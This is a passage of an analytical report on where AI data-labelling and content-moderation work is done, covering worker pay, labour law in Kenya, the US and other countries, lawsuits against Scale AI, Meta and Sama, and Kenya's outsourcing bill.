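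Scale AI sets pay partly by the local cost of living, so Canadian annotators presumably cost more than Indian ones. NVIDIA nevertheless got almost four times as many of its general annotators from Canada as from India, so cheap labour cannot have been its only concern. None of the annotators for the general, science or coding questions came from Kenya, which features in much of the reporting on data work. These figures come from one dataset, whose annotation began around August 2024, and other projects may differ.

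The best baseline for detecting arbitrage would be the number of people in each country who could do a given task and would accept the pay. Researchers could then compare countries with similar numbers of such people and similar wages but different laws, to see which got more work. None of the available counts is detailed enough for this comparison.

### The demand for experts

As models improve, it takes more knowledge to judge their answers. Someone with no training in chemistry, for example, probably can't tell which of two reaction mechanisms is correct. Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025, directly or through vendors, even though they had access to the strongest models. For their own dataset, Wang and colleagues required annotators to have a relevant degree to judge science questions and software engineering experience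 to judge code.

Some evidence suggests that such work goes to rich countries. Canada's share of the science annotators was about as high as its share of the general ones, and Smart Ecosystem's advertisement for sound-engineering experts preferred applicants in the United States. For coding, however, India's share was seven times as high as for general questions. The benchmark *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which tests AI agents that operate a computer, relied entirely on annotators from poorer countries, with 56 percent in India, 24 percent in Nigeria and the rest in Brazil, Pakistan and Ethiopia. The vendor generally looked for people with at least a bachelor's degree, plus coding experience for the technical tasks. The group may have been small, since the percentages are consistent with a group of just 25.

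Chinese labelling centres also select workers for skill. A manager at the factory in Chongqing told Wu and colleagues that it chose people for mathematical tasks by their marks in the national exam. Labelling some medical images in China requires medical training.

The differences probably arise because some kinds of expertise apply in more places than others. Python is the same in Lagos as in Toronto, so an AI developer can hire programmers almost anywhere. Advice on a Californian lease needs someone who knows Californian law, and most such people live in California. Medicine is somewhere in between, because the human body is the same everywhere but approved drugs and treatment guidelines vary. If this is right, legal feedback work should stay close to the market it serves, while coding feedback work should spread to wherever good programmers charge less.

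Experts are also hard to count because many ordinary data workers are graduates. Most of the Egyptian respondents had a technical degree and earned an average of $1.22 an hour, and one engineer in a focus group wondered whether leaving the degree off a profile would bring in more work. Pidoux and colleagues argue that when outsourcing firms hire graduates for tasks that clients regard as unskilled, it shows that the clients moved the work to save money rather than to find skills.

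Second, job advertisements exaggerate how much work there is. Drawing on an investigation by the news organisation Africa Uncensored, Mushro writes that vendors such as Mindrift post huge numbers of openings for "tutors" and "trainers". The work is often less skilled than the titles suggest, and applicants can wait a long time for a task. She sees the same problem at Mercor, another vendor. The number of vacancies a vendor advertises in a country is therefore a poor guide to how many people it pays there.

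### Language, history and economic collapse

Several factors other than law help explain where data work is done. Language is probably the most important one for rating text. In the NVIDIA dataset, 7.1 percent of the annotators for other languages were in South Korea, 5 percent in Italy and 4.4 percent in Japan. These are rich countries with relatively strong legal protection, but most speakers of Korean, Italian and Japanese live there, so a developer that wants its model to speak good Korean has little choice about where to hire.

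Developers can hire in more countries when a language is widely spoken, and which countries those are often depends on colonial history. Benin, a former French colony, supplied 2.1 percent of the annotators for other languages, four times as many as Belgium, presumably because its people could judge answers in French. *The problem with annotation. Human labour and outsourcing between France and Madagascar* (2023) traces a complete supply chain between France and Madagascar, another former colony. English plays the same role in Kenya, Nigeria, India and the Philippines. The effect of colonial ties is hard to separate from that of low wages, since most former colonies are poorer than the countries that ruled them.

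Workers who share a language can still be treated differently depending on where they live, and clients don't always choose the cheapest. Mushro reports that clients prefer European Spanish and that voice recordings from Spain can pay more than three times as much as those from Latin America. She also cites research on the platform Freelancer, which found that Latin American workers were 42 percent less likely than workers in Spain to win jobs from Spanish employers.

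Wu and colleagues observe that researchers tend to study places where they live or whose languages they speak, which helps explain why there is so much research on French- and English-speaking Africa and so little on China. Some countries may seem more important than they are because more people have studied them.

Time zones matter more for outsourcing firms whose managers talk to a client every day than for platforms, where small tasks can wait until someone picks them up. Overlapping office hours give Latin America an advantage with American clients and Africa an advantage with European ones. The Egyptian respondents, who worked on platforms, were most active between 5 and 9 in the morning, when most people in western Europe are asleep or just getting up. They were less active on Sundays, which the researchers take as a sign that the clients are in Europe, the United States and parts of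 Asia. These patterns would be consistent with clients posting tasks during the working week and workers doing them whenever they have time.

Economic collapse can quickly create a supply of workers. Venezuela went through years of hyperinflation, and many people there began using dollars in daily life, so work for foreign companies became attractive even at very low rates. Mushro attributes Venezuela's large number of annotators mainly to the lack of reliable jobs. But a collapse can also weaken enforcement of labour law, so a vendor that recruits heavily in such a country could be responding to low wages or to weak protection for workers.

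Migration might help to show whether platforms look for workers with weak legal protection. Many Venezuelans have left for Colombia, Peru, Ecuador and Chile, and Mushro thinks this partly explains why so many annotators live there. An annotator who moves from Caracas to Santiago and keeps working for the same platform comes under a different country's labour law. A platform looking for weak protection would have a reason to give that annotator less work after the move. The platform's own records could show whether that happens.

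## What protection do data workers have in different countries?

Most countries reserve their main labour rights for employees, so an annotator who works as an independent contractor may gain little from Chile's labour law after moving from Caracas to Santiago. Protecting these workers is also difficult because, as ILAW Network's *Crowded Out of Protection* (2025) points out, much online crowdwork crosses borders while its regulation remains mostly local.

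### The law on paper

Courts in Kenya, India, the Philippines, Colombia, the United States and Germany can all examine how people do their work to decide whether they are employees, even if they were hired as contractors. A company that sets the hours, gives detailed instructions and penalises poor results looks like an employer.

In Germany's best-known case on online platforms, the Federal Labour Court ruled in 2020 that a man who did small jobs through an app was an employee. He mostly photographed product displays in shops and petrol stations, and had completed 2,978 jobs in 11 months when the platform dropped him. The court found that the platform's detailed instructions and its rewards for regular work left him little real independence. An annotator in Germany could argue much the same, and a European Union directive on platform work should make the argument easier to win. India's new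 labour codes, in force since November 2025, treat platform workers as a separate group who may receive social insurance but have no right to the minimum wage.

The table shows the main rights of employees. Some countries also let contractors join unions.

| | Minimum wage for piecework | Mental harm | Dismissal | Unions | Client's liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Applies in principle | General duty to protect health | Valid reason and a hearing | Constitutional right | In dispute in the courts |
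| India | Applies | General duty to protect health | Notice and compensation for redundancy | Legal right, but strikes need notice | For contract workers' unpaid wages |
| Philippines | Applies | Workplace mental health policy | Only for causes listed in law | Constitutional right | For a contractor's unpaid wages |
| Colombia | Applies | Employer must assess psychological risks | Compensation if there is no just cause | Constitutional right | If the work is part of the client's normal business |
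| United States | Applies | General duty to protect health | No reason needed in almost every state | Legal right | If the client shares control of the work |
| Germany | Applies | Employer must assess psychological risks | Justification after six months, except in small firms | Constitutional right, plus works councils | For unpaid minimum wages in some subcontracting chains |

Of the six countries, the United States gives employees the least protection against dismissal. A Philippine employer needs a legally recognised cause to dismiss someone, while most American employers need none. A developer that cared only about dismissing people quickly would have a reason to keep its annotators in Texas.

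Minimum wages differ widely between countries. The American federal minimum of $7.25 an hour is nearly five times the $1.50 or so that Sama's staff earned in the Nairobi trial. Germany's minimum rose to €13.90 an hour in January 2026. Inflation can also make a legal minimum nearly worthless. Venezuela set its minimum wage at 130 bolívars a month in March 2022, and by the end of 2025 that was worth less than a dollar.

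The rules on client liability mostly suit domestic subcontracting, such as a factory that hires cleaners through an agency. A Filipino annotator whose vendor stopped paying might have a claim against a client in San Francisco, but would need a court with jurisdiction over that client. Kenyan judges have faced this problem in the lawsuits against Meta. The annotator would also need to know whom to sue. Du and Okolo note that workers have few places to take a complaint.

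### Employees on short contracts

Workers at outsourcing companies are usually employees, so the rights in the table should apply to them. The survey by Pidoux and colleagues gives some idea of how well those rights protect workers in Kenya, where almost all of its respondents lived. Of the 63 people who described their contracts, 15 had contracts of less than three months, 5 had three to six months, and 22 had six to twelve months. Only 14 had contracts of more than a year, and 7 had no contract.

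Short contracts legally weaken workers' protection against dismissal, because an employer needs a valid reason to dismiss someone during a contract but usually doesn't need one to let the contract expire. Of the 55 people who answered a question about renewals, 20 reported at least three, and 18 of those 20 had worked for Sama. The company evidently needed these workers for longer than a single contract, but it kept the option of letting them go every few months.

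Of the respondents who answered questions about their hours, 44 percent had contracts for more than eight hours a day, but 61 percent worked more than eight. Pidoux and colleagues regard this as a breach of an eight-hour legal standard. However, a nine-hour day isn't necessarily unlawful in Kenya, where the general wages order permits 52 hours over six days. Unpaid extra hours would be a clearer breach.

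Of the 58 respondents who answered the survey's question about monthly pay, 5 earned less than $100, 8 earned $100 to $250, 34 earned $251 to $500, and 9 earned more than $500. Pidoux and colleagues compare these figures with average Kenyan earnings of $590 a month and state that 72 percent of respondents earned $500 or less. That percentage leaves out the five who earned less than $100, and including them raises it to 81 percent.

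These wages are low compared with the Kenyan average but high compared with the Kenyan minimum, which was about $120 a month at the time of the Nairobi trial. The fairer comparison depends partly on the worker. All the union members who helped to write the study have university degrees, so they would probably otherwise earn more than the minimum wage for unskilled labour.

The survey can't show how common these conditions are. The African Content Moderators Union sent the questionnaire through its own network, 83 percent of respondents were out of work, and many had worked on projects that ended in disputes. People with a grievance were probably more likely to answer. The survey is better evidence of how contracts at Sama and Majorel worked, since respondents had little reason to misreport how long theirs lasted.

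It also helps to explain why written rights go unused. Labour law relies largely on workers to complain, but 52 of the 63 people who answered a question about problems at work reported a fear of reprisal for speaking up, and 42 were troubled by strict confidentiality agreements. Workers can also need some effort to see their contracts. For *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026), researchers helped three workers in Kenya and two in Nigeria to request their personal data from Teleperformance and Sama under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Four of the five received their contracts.

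Evidence from other countries is similar, though none of it comes from a random sample. The human rights organisation Equidem studied 116 data workers in Colombia, Kenya and the Philippines and found multiple labour rights violations and harm from disturbing content, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Migrant data workers employed by third-party cos. for multinational tech firms* (2025). *Where does AI come from?* (2025) found that data workers in Madagascar have employment contracts, office equipment and daily contact with colleagues. But foreign demand fluctuates, so the contracts are often short, late payment is common, and wages have not kept up with inflation. A local firm with crowded offices and one or two foreign clients may lack the money to offer more secure jobs. Stricter labour law would not fix that unless clients also paid more or committed to longer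 projects.

### Ratings and pay on platforms

Most platform workers lack even these short employment contracts. Fairwork, a research network based at the University of Oxford and the WZB research centre in Berlin, rates platforms on five principles: pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Each principle is worth two points, and a platform can earn the second only after earning the first. A score of ten out of ten means only that a platform meets minimum standards.

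In Fairwork's 2023 ratings, reported by the Oxford Internet Institute, no platform scored above five. Prolific, which many academic researchers use, got five, Appen three, and Scale AI's Remotasks one. Amazon Mechanical Turk and Microworkers got zero. Fairwork awards points only for what it can verify, so a zero may mean that a platform treats workers badly or that it would not supply evidence. Fairwork's newer ratings (2025) cover 16 platforms, including Remotasks, Mechanical Turk and Translated, which supplied annotators for NVIDIA's preference dataset. Workplace Insight's *Online gig economy is failing* reports that most of the platforms still fall short of basic labour standards.

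Workers for the same vendor can have different levels of legal protection. Appen reportedly has more than a million workers, including remote freelancers and on-site employees. Fairwork (2025) assessed Appen's on-site work for the first time, at a centre in Imus, south of Manila, and listed changes that Appen had made. An employee at the centre can rely on Philippine rules on dismissal, but a freelancer in Imus who labels similar data for Appen would first have to persuade a court that the freelance contract was a sham.

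The clients' bargaining power may limit what vendors can offer. The Dutch research organisation SOMO, in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026), traces these conditions to the technology companies that buy the work. Tech Policy Press' *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* cites SOMO's finding that almost 500 companies collect or label data for AI, and that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia use at least 30 of them. Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, adds that Amazon has 18 suppliers and that a single technology company accounts for 48 percent of one vendor's profits. A vendor that depends on one client can't easily refuse a price cut, especially if that client has many other suppliers and can easily drop the vendor.

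Dias writes that Google ended its contract with Appen after American data workers demanded a pay rise from $10 to $14 an hour. The timing doesn't prove that the demand was the reason, but if it was, Google was reacting to the price of labour, or to workers organising, in its home country.

The vendors and clients dispute the general picture, but Appen, Scale AI and Amazon gave no hourly wage in their replies. Appen told SOMO that it introduced fair pay rates in 2025 and offers contributors counselling. Scale AI stressed that people choose when and how much they work. Amazon said it works with suppliers to strengthen protections for workers.

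Dias found one task that shows how platforms adjust pay to location. It paid people to photograph and film their identity documents, offering $25 in the United States, $9 in Brazil, and $7 in India, the Philippines and Mexico. Relative to local minimum wages, the Brazilian payment was larger than the American one. At 2024 rates, $9 was about seven hours' pay at the Brazilian minimum wage, while $25 was about three and a half hours' pay at the US federal minimum. The client therefore saves money by recruiting in Brazil, even though Brazilians may find the offer more tempting than Americans do.

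Nominal pay rates also overstate what contractors take home. Brazilians who checked posts for Meta through Appen could earn $3.50 for successfully classifying 40 posts in an hour, well above Brazil's minimum wage, but Dias reports that in many cases they received nothing.

### Contractors in a rich country

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA (a union for workers at Google's parent company, Alphabet) and the campaign group TechEquity, tests whether weak labour law is mainly a problem of poor countries. If it were, American annotators should be much better off. The study draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and 15 longer interviews.

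The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. The hourly rate was about twice the federal minimum wage, but only about three-fifths of the median American hourly wage (roughly $24 in 2024) and below California's minimum for employees ($16.50 in 2025). Only 23 percent of respondents had health insurance from their employer, which is how most working-age Americans get it. A quarter relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.

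Unpaid waiting reduces the hourly rate further. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks to appear, and 26 percent spent more than eight. 30 percent said they were paid for this time. Someone paid $15 an hour for 29 hours a week earns $435, so another eight hours of unpaid waiting would reduce their effective rate to $11.76 an hour.

AWU-CWA and TechEquity conclude that working conditions in the United States resemble those in poorer countries, and that the industry is driving a race to the bottom everywhere. Annotators in both places do report insecure work, poor training and little say over how they do their jobs, and many earn well below their country's average. But $15 an hour is about ten times what Sama paid in Nairobi. The survey therefore gives good reason to doubt that American law protects annotators well, but much less reason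 to think that location no longer affects labour costs. Like the Kenyan survey, it came from a union, so its respondents may be unhappier than American annotators in general.

Some American contractors don't need much protection. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), recruiters were offering civil rights lawyers up to $400 an hour in October 2026 to help train models, almost 27 times the median in the survey. A lawyer who can earn that much elsewhere can buy health insurance and leave a bad project, so the lack of employee rights does her little harm. Generalists with few other offers need those rights most.

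Human Rights Watch describes contractor status as a way for American platforms, including those for food delivery and taxi rides, to avoid taxes and employers' obligations. An AI vendor can save a lot this way, though far less than it would by moving the work abroad. In the invented example of countries A and B, turning A's employees into contractors might save most of the roughly $7 per usable hour that compliance and a binding minimum wage cost, whereas moving the work to B would save about $20. A company can also do both, as a platform does when it uses contractors in Kenya.

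### Lawsuits against American vendors

Whether this use of contractors is lawful depends on the state. California's ABC test treats a worker as an employee unless the company proves that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independent trade in the same kind of work.

A data vendor would struggle with this test because the vendor has to prove all three points. The detailed guidelines and quality checks that clients use to keep labels consistent are also evidence of control. Labelling is the vendor's usual business, and few annotators run their own labelling business.

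Steve McKinney, a former Scale AI worker, sued the company on these grounds in December 2024. He alleged that its software took regular screenshots of workers' computers and that the company cut their pay when tasks took longer than it had estimated. King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million* reports that Scale AI agreed to settle for that sum while denying liability, and that a San Francisco court gave preliminary approval. King & Siegel is a law firm that represents employees, so it benefits from making such claims look strong.

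The $12.5 million settlement covers people who worked for Scale AI or Smart Ecosystem, or through the staffing firm HireArt, while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. A Kenyan who did the same tasks on Remotasks gets nothing from it, and neither does someone in Nevada. The settlement amount is about 0.04 percent of Scale AI's $29 billion valuation in Meta's 2025 investment. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether annotators are employees, and other vendors can still argue that they aren't.

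Another lawsuit against Scale AI suggests that a worker's classification may have little to do with the work itself. Chloe Agape, who lived in New York, worked for the company first as a contractor, then as an hourly employee, and finally on a salary. According to Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit*, she alleges that she did similar work in all three roles and missed meal breaks and wages even after she became an employee. If so, becoming an employee gave her rights that the company failed to respect. Scale AI replied that it works to ensure fair pay and would defend itself against inaccurate claims.

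She filed that suit in May 2025, on the day the US Department of Labor dropped its investigation of Scale AI, HireArt and the platform Upwork. The investigation had begun by August 2024, and Gazetteer SF links its end to the Trump administration's looser enforcement of the rules on contract work. Federal wage law had not changed, but the end of the investigation left American annotators more dependent for protection on living in a state with strict laws and on finding a lawyer.

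Clarkson Law Firm's *AI Taskers and Trainers* describes the firm's class actions against the vendors Scale AI and Surge AI over unpaid training, unpaid overtime and time limits that could leave workers with no pay for a task. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025), the complaint against Surge AI alleges that the company deliberately misclassified its annotators and gained a "major windfall in labor costs". Mercor, which supplies workers to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, faces a similar claim in a Texas federal court. Koo's *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says* (2026) puts the number of workers at more than 30,000.

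Mercor's response could matter more than the size of the claim. *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit* (Morse, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Mercor asked the judge to send the case to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a court. Vendors commonly require arbitration in their terms, as HumanSignal's *Terms of Use* do for most claims by annotators. American companies can also require workers to bring such claims one at a time, which the Supreme Court upheld for employees in 2018. Few lawyers will pursue a claim for a few hundred dollars in unpaid waiting time unless they can combine it with thousands of others, so an arbitration clause can reduce a vendor's expected liability without moving any work elsewhere.

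American workers have also tried to hold the vendor's client liable. Reece Young and Ashley Velez watched violent and sexual videos for TikTok while working for independent moderation firms, and they sued TikTok and its owner, ByteDance, for the psychological harm. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion to Dismiss* (2023), the main question was whether they had adequately alleged control by TikTok. Courthouse News reports that the judge dismissed a claim under California's unfair-competition law. The rest of the suit went ahead, which means only that the allegations, if true, could make the client liable.

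ByteDance had argued that it could not be liable where workers' compensation applies. Workers' compensation is the American insurance system that pays injured employees without proof of fault and, in exchange, usually stops them from suing their employer. Contractors don't have this insurance, but they aren't barred from suing either. A group of Scale AI's contractors has sued over psychological harm from violent material, in a case reported by National Law Review as *Schuster v. Scale AI*. A vendor that uses contractors to avoid employers' duties may therefore face negligence claims that an employer would not.

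A vendor worried about any of these claims could recruit fewer people in California and more in states such as Texas or Florida, where annotators could do most of the same tasks, still at American wages. This would be regulatory arbitrage within one country. It would be easier to recognise than a move to Kenya because lower wages would be less of a reason for it.

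## Does the work move when a country's courts or laws change?

Kenya is the closest thing to a test. Between 2022 and 2024, its courts made foreign clients more likely to be held responsible for conditions at their Kenyan vendors, while Kenyan wages stayed far below those in the clients' home countries. If clients had chosen Kenya partly to avoid liability, some of the work should have left.

The lawsuits come mostly from content moderators, who review posts on social networks and decide which to remove. Moderation is related to annotation and often uses the same vendors. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes people who worked on Meta, TikTok and ChatGPT contracts making shared demands of the technology companies.

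### The lawsuits against Meta

In May 2022 Daniel Motaung, a former Facebook moderator, sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, over working conditions in Nairobi (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech*, 2026). Another 43 moderators went to court in March 2023. They argued that Meta was responsible because it benefited from their work and controlled parts of it, according to *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (2026), the Italian version of the same investigation. The group, which later grew to more than 180, also sued Majorel, the vendor due to take over from Sama, alleging that it refused to hire Sama's former moderators.

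Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over a foreign company. A Nairobi court rejected that argument in February 2023, as did the Court of Appeal in September 2024. The rulings allowed the moderators to sue Meta in Kenya but didn't decide whether Meta owed them anything. Workers could already sue Sama there because it employed them in Kenya, so the new legal risk was to its client, Meta.

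A separate case shows that an outsourced office can create other legal risks. Two Ethiopians and a Kenyan campaign group are suing Meta in Nairobi over hate speech on Facebook during the Tigray war. Gathimba (2026) explains in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that the High Court accepted the case because Facebook had a content review centre in Nairobi when they filed it in December 2022. Meta had pointed out that it is not registered in Kenya and that Facebook's terms require disputes to go to American courts. The petitioners want a $1.6 billion fund for victims, according to TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims*. A client worried about such cases would have reason to avoid local offices, even if it treated the workers there well.

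The moderators' dispute was still unresolved in November 2026, when Ngugi (2026) covered it in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*. Nabiswa reports in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* that more than 100 former workers are still seeking accountability.

Some legal claims are enormous compared with the wages of the workers who bring them. Muthoni reports on a suit against Meta and Sama's Kenyan company in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. At about 129 shillings to the dollar, the claim comes to $28 million, or roughly $930,000 per person. If each moderator had worked full-time for two years, even a 1 percent chance of paying the whole sum would add almost $2 to the expected cost of an hour's work. Some moderators earned as little as $1.50 an hour. Courts often award far less than claimants ask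 for, but liability could plausibly matter as much as pay for this kind of work.

### Moderation left, but labelling stayed

Sama had been doing most of Facebook's moderation for Africa. In January 2023 it announced that it would leave the business, and Meta later told the High Court that the work stopped that March. The announcement came before any Kenyan court had ruled on whether Meta could be sued, so the rulings can't have caused it. Motaung's lawsuit might have, or the bad publicity that began with a *Time* investigation in February 2022, or the approaching end of the contract. Sama cited the economic climate.

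Meta first planned to keep the work in Nairobi but switch vendors to Majorel, which already moderated TikTok videos there. This suggests Meta was not trying to escape Kenyan law, although it may have expected the courts to rule that they had no jurisdiction over it. In March 2023 a Kenyan judge temporarily barred Meta from moving the work to Majorel.

The work then reportedly went to Ghana. GIZ's *Fragmented Responsibility* presents the move as Meta's response to moderators who had organised for better conditions, and says it left more than 180 workers "without recourse". That phrase is too strong, since the workers are still suing in Kenya. GIZ relies on a single press report for the move.

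The order of events fits regulatory arbitrage, but it fits other explanations too. Meta may have wanted to get away from an organised workforce or from reporters, or it may have moved because the judge's order had blocked its replacement in Nairobi. Ghana's written law also forbids unfair dismissal, so it was not an obvious attraction. The more relevant difference was that no Ghanaian court had ruled that a vendor's workers could sue its foreign client. Any protection this gave Meta may not last, because by April 2025 lawyers were preparing claims for moderators in Accra.

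Labelling stayed in Nairobi when moderation left. TechCabal reports that Sama turned from moderation to labelling data for AI, with Microsoft, Google and Walmart among its clients. The labellers worked for the same vendor and under the same courts as the moderators had, so if the chance of being sued in Kenya had been enough to drive clients away, labelling should have left too. Clients may have feared claims for psychological harm, which are much less likely from someone who draws boxes around cars. They may equally have feared headlines about traumatised workers. Disturbing material increases both risks, so this comparison can't show which one mattered to clients.

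Meta kept buying work from Sama in Nairobi for 19 months after the Court of Appeal's ruling. In April 2026 it ended a contract that involved recordings from smart glasses, and Sama announced 1,108 redundancies. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama had tried to keep the work.

Vendors' margins may also help explain why labelling stayed. TechCabal cites three Sama employees who said they earned $2 an hour although business partners had proposed $12. If a client pays anything like six times the wage, the vendor can absorb substantial extra legal costs before it has to raise its prices.

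A case from Spain suggests that the trouble lies partly in moderation itself. In January 2024 a Barcelona labour court found that a moderator's psychological illness came from reviewing content for Meta. In April 2025 Meta ended its contract there, and the TELUS subsidiary that ran the office announced about 2,000 job losses. Spain is much richer than Kenya and has strong employment law, yet moderation work left both countries after workers went to court. However, Meta may simply have needed fewer moderators, because it was relaxing its moderation generally. Gathimba recalls that in January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg had announced the end of fact-checking in the United States.

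Work also stayed in California, where a strict test for contractor status has applied to most industries since 2020. Scale AI went on using annotators there for years, as the period covered by its settlement shows.

Moderation is an imperfect stand-in for annotation. Moderators see violent and sexual material every day, so their employers face larger claims than most annotation vendors do, and the Kenyan cases probably overstate how strongly annotation would respond to a court ruling. But moderation is also harder to move, which would make the cases understate the response. A social network needs moderators around the clock, whereas annotation usually comes in projects that end after a few weeks or months, and a client can place the next one elsewhere without closing anything.

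### Remotasks leaves Kenya

A platform can leave even more easily. In March 2024 Scale AI's Remotasks stopped offering tasks to people in Kenya, giving many workers little warning. Sama had to issue redundancy notices under Kenya's Employment Act when it lost the smart-glasses work, but Remotasks treated its workers as contractors and could close their accounts.

Remotasks left Kenya 13 months after the first ruling against Meta and six months before the Court of Appeal ruled. If Scale AI was worried about Kenyan courts, it acted before the law was settled. But Remotasks also closed to workers in Nigeria and Pakistan at around the same time, and neither country had a comparable case against a foreign client, so a cause common to all three countries is more likely. Scale AI may have had trouble with the quality of the work or with people selling and sharing accounts, or its clients may have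 wanted more specialists and fewer people for simple tasks.

The exit may also explain why none of the annotators Scale AI found for NVIDIA's preference dataset lived in Kenya, since their work began about five months later. The lack of annotators in Kenya is therefore weak evidence of whether Kenyans could have done the work.

### Two laws with the same name

In December 2024 Kenya's president, William Ruto, told an audience in Nairobi, "We have changed the law," and promised that nobody would take outsourcing companies to court again "on any matter". Nation's *Kenyan draft law sparks outrage for shielding tech companies from lawsuits* (2025) also quotes him as saying that Sama had planned to move to Uganda "because many of us were giving them trouble".

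Kenya had not changed its law on outsourcing. Two bills before its parliament were both called the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024, but only one dealt with outsourcing.

| | National Assembly Bill 49 | Senate Bill 51 |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Kimani Ichung'wah | Aaron Cheruiyot |
| Main subjects | Banking, microfinance, product standards, special economic zones | Foreign investment, employment, workplace safety, housing, land, counterfeiting |
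| Outsourcing clause | No | Yes |
| Progress | In force since 27 December 2024 | Passed by the Senate on 7 August 2025 |

Ruto signed the first bill on 11 December 2024. *Kenya enacts Business Laws (Amendment) Act, 2024* (2025), a summary of the resulting law by the accountancy firm EY, does not list the Employment Act among the laws amended. The outsourcing bill did not have its first reading in the Senate until March 2025, according to *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (2024), a page on Mzalendo's website, which tracks Kenyan legislation.

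The shared name has misled later writers. GIZ, for example, says a "2024 Kenyan business law" already shields companies like Meta from liability for their subcontractors' working conditions, but the Act that took effect in 2024 contains no such protection.

The outsourcing bill has moved slowly. In September 2025 tech workers asked the High Court to find that the Senate had passed it unconstitutionally (Nderi, 2025, *Kenya: Tech workers challenge bill that prioritizes foreign investment over worker rights*). The petition did not stop the bill. allAfrica reports that Ichung'wah was explaining its employment provisions to the National Assembly around the start of July 2026.

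The bill's progress after that is less clear. The Italian version of the investigation by Atieno and colleagues dates parliamentary approval to August 2026, which may refer to a vote in the National Assembly or be a mistake for the Senate's vote a year earlier. Mzalendo's page still listed the president's assent as outstanding in late November 2026. Ruto signed six other bills on 26 November, and allAfrica's report on the ceremony does not mention this one. The bill was therefore probably not yet law at the beginning of December.

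### What the outsourcing clause would do

Some reports describe *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (Parliament of Kenya, 2024) as holding outsourcing firms liable, and others describe it as protecting technology companies. The bill's text gives some support to both descriptions.

Clause 11 would add a new section to the Employment Act for outsourcing companies and providers of IT services. A vendor of either kind would have to give its employees the tools they need, even if the client owns the tools. It would also be "responsible for any claim raised by an employee" under the contract of employment, and could not argue in its defence that someone else had benefited from the work. Sama, for instance, could not answer a moderator's claim for unpaid wages by saying the moderation was for Facebook.

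The clause therefore makes the vendor's liability explicit but doesn't mention the client's, so any protection for Meta would depend on how judges read it. A judge might decide that if the vendor must answer for every claim, the client need not answer for any. Cheruiyot's defence of the bill supports that reading. According to Kenyans.co.ke, he stressed that the employment agreement is between the Kenyan worker and the outsourcing company, and that Kenyan law applies to disputes between them.

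Workers would have several replies. The clause covers only claims under the contract of employment, but the lawsuits against Meta also rest on constitutional rights. According to an article summarised by Kivuva in *Kenya's President Wades Into Meta Lawsuits*, the lawsuits were therefore expected to continue whatever happened to the bill. A worker might also argue that the client was the real employer.

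The bill's definition of outsourcing covers the transfer of an organisation's activities "and decision rights" to another company. A client that writes the guidelines, checks the answers and decides what counts as correct has arguably kept the decision rights, in which case the arrangement might not be outsourcing under the bill.

If judges did read the clause as shielding clients, workers could lose even though the bill makes somebody liable for every claim, because a vendor is much less likely than Meta to have $28 million to pay 30 people. A commercial lawyer told TechCabal that such rigid liability could deter large outsourcing companies. The bill could therefore make Kenya more attractive to clients and less attractive to the vendors that Ruto was trying to reassure.

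Its effect on people who work from home is also uncertain. The new definition of "employee" includes someone who performs duties remotely within an outsourcing arrangement, which might help an annotator whose vendor calls her a contractor. But it also refers to people "employed for wages or a salary", and a platform would say its workers are not. Ichung'wah told MPs the change would fully recognise remote workers. Gig workers were not convinced, and Kipruto reports in *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* that they asked for changes to three clauses, which they said favoured foreign investors.

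### Countries competing for the work

Ruto presented the change as a way to compete with India and the Philippines for outsourcing jobs. Kihaki (2024) reports in *Outrage over proposed law to gag tech workers* that Cheruiyot made much the same case, arguing that the sector already employs thousands of Kenyans and could employ millions. He said Kenya's fluent English speakers and many tech-savvy young people had already attracted outsourcing companies. If he is right, Kenya has advantages that don't depend on weak law, so it is less obvious that it needs to protect clients from lawsuits.

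Cheruiyot also explained that the trade ministry had collected proposals for the bill from various industries and put forward the outsourcing clause on behalf of outsourcing companies. In their petition, the workers go further and blame intense lobbying by major technology companies and their local vendors. Cheruiyot's account is better evidence of the industry's influence because he had no reason to exaggerate it, but it doesn't show that Meta or any other client asked for the clause.

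Workers had less success getting a hearing. Nation reports that they asked in March 2025 to address the Senate and sent it four detailed memoranda by April, but they say it adopted none of their recommendations. The Data Labelers Association, whose members do annotation, was among the groups opposing the bill, so the dispute has spread beyond moderation. Mercy Mutemi, a lawyer for the moderators, agrees that Kenyan law should cover gig and platform work but says this bill protects only the companies.

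The threat to leave for Uganda was credible because Sama already had an office there. But it was also easy to make, and the only public account of it comes from a president who was promoting a change in the law. Sama did not carry it out. In April 2026, with the outsourcing bill still unfinished, it still had at least 1,108 people in Nairobi to make redundant. It may have stayed because moving was expensive, because it expected the bill to pass, or because it had never seriously meant to go.

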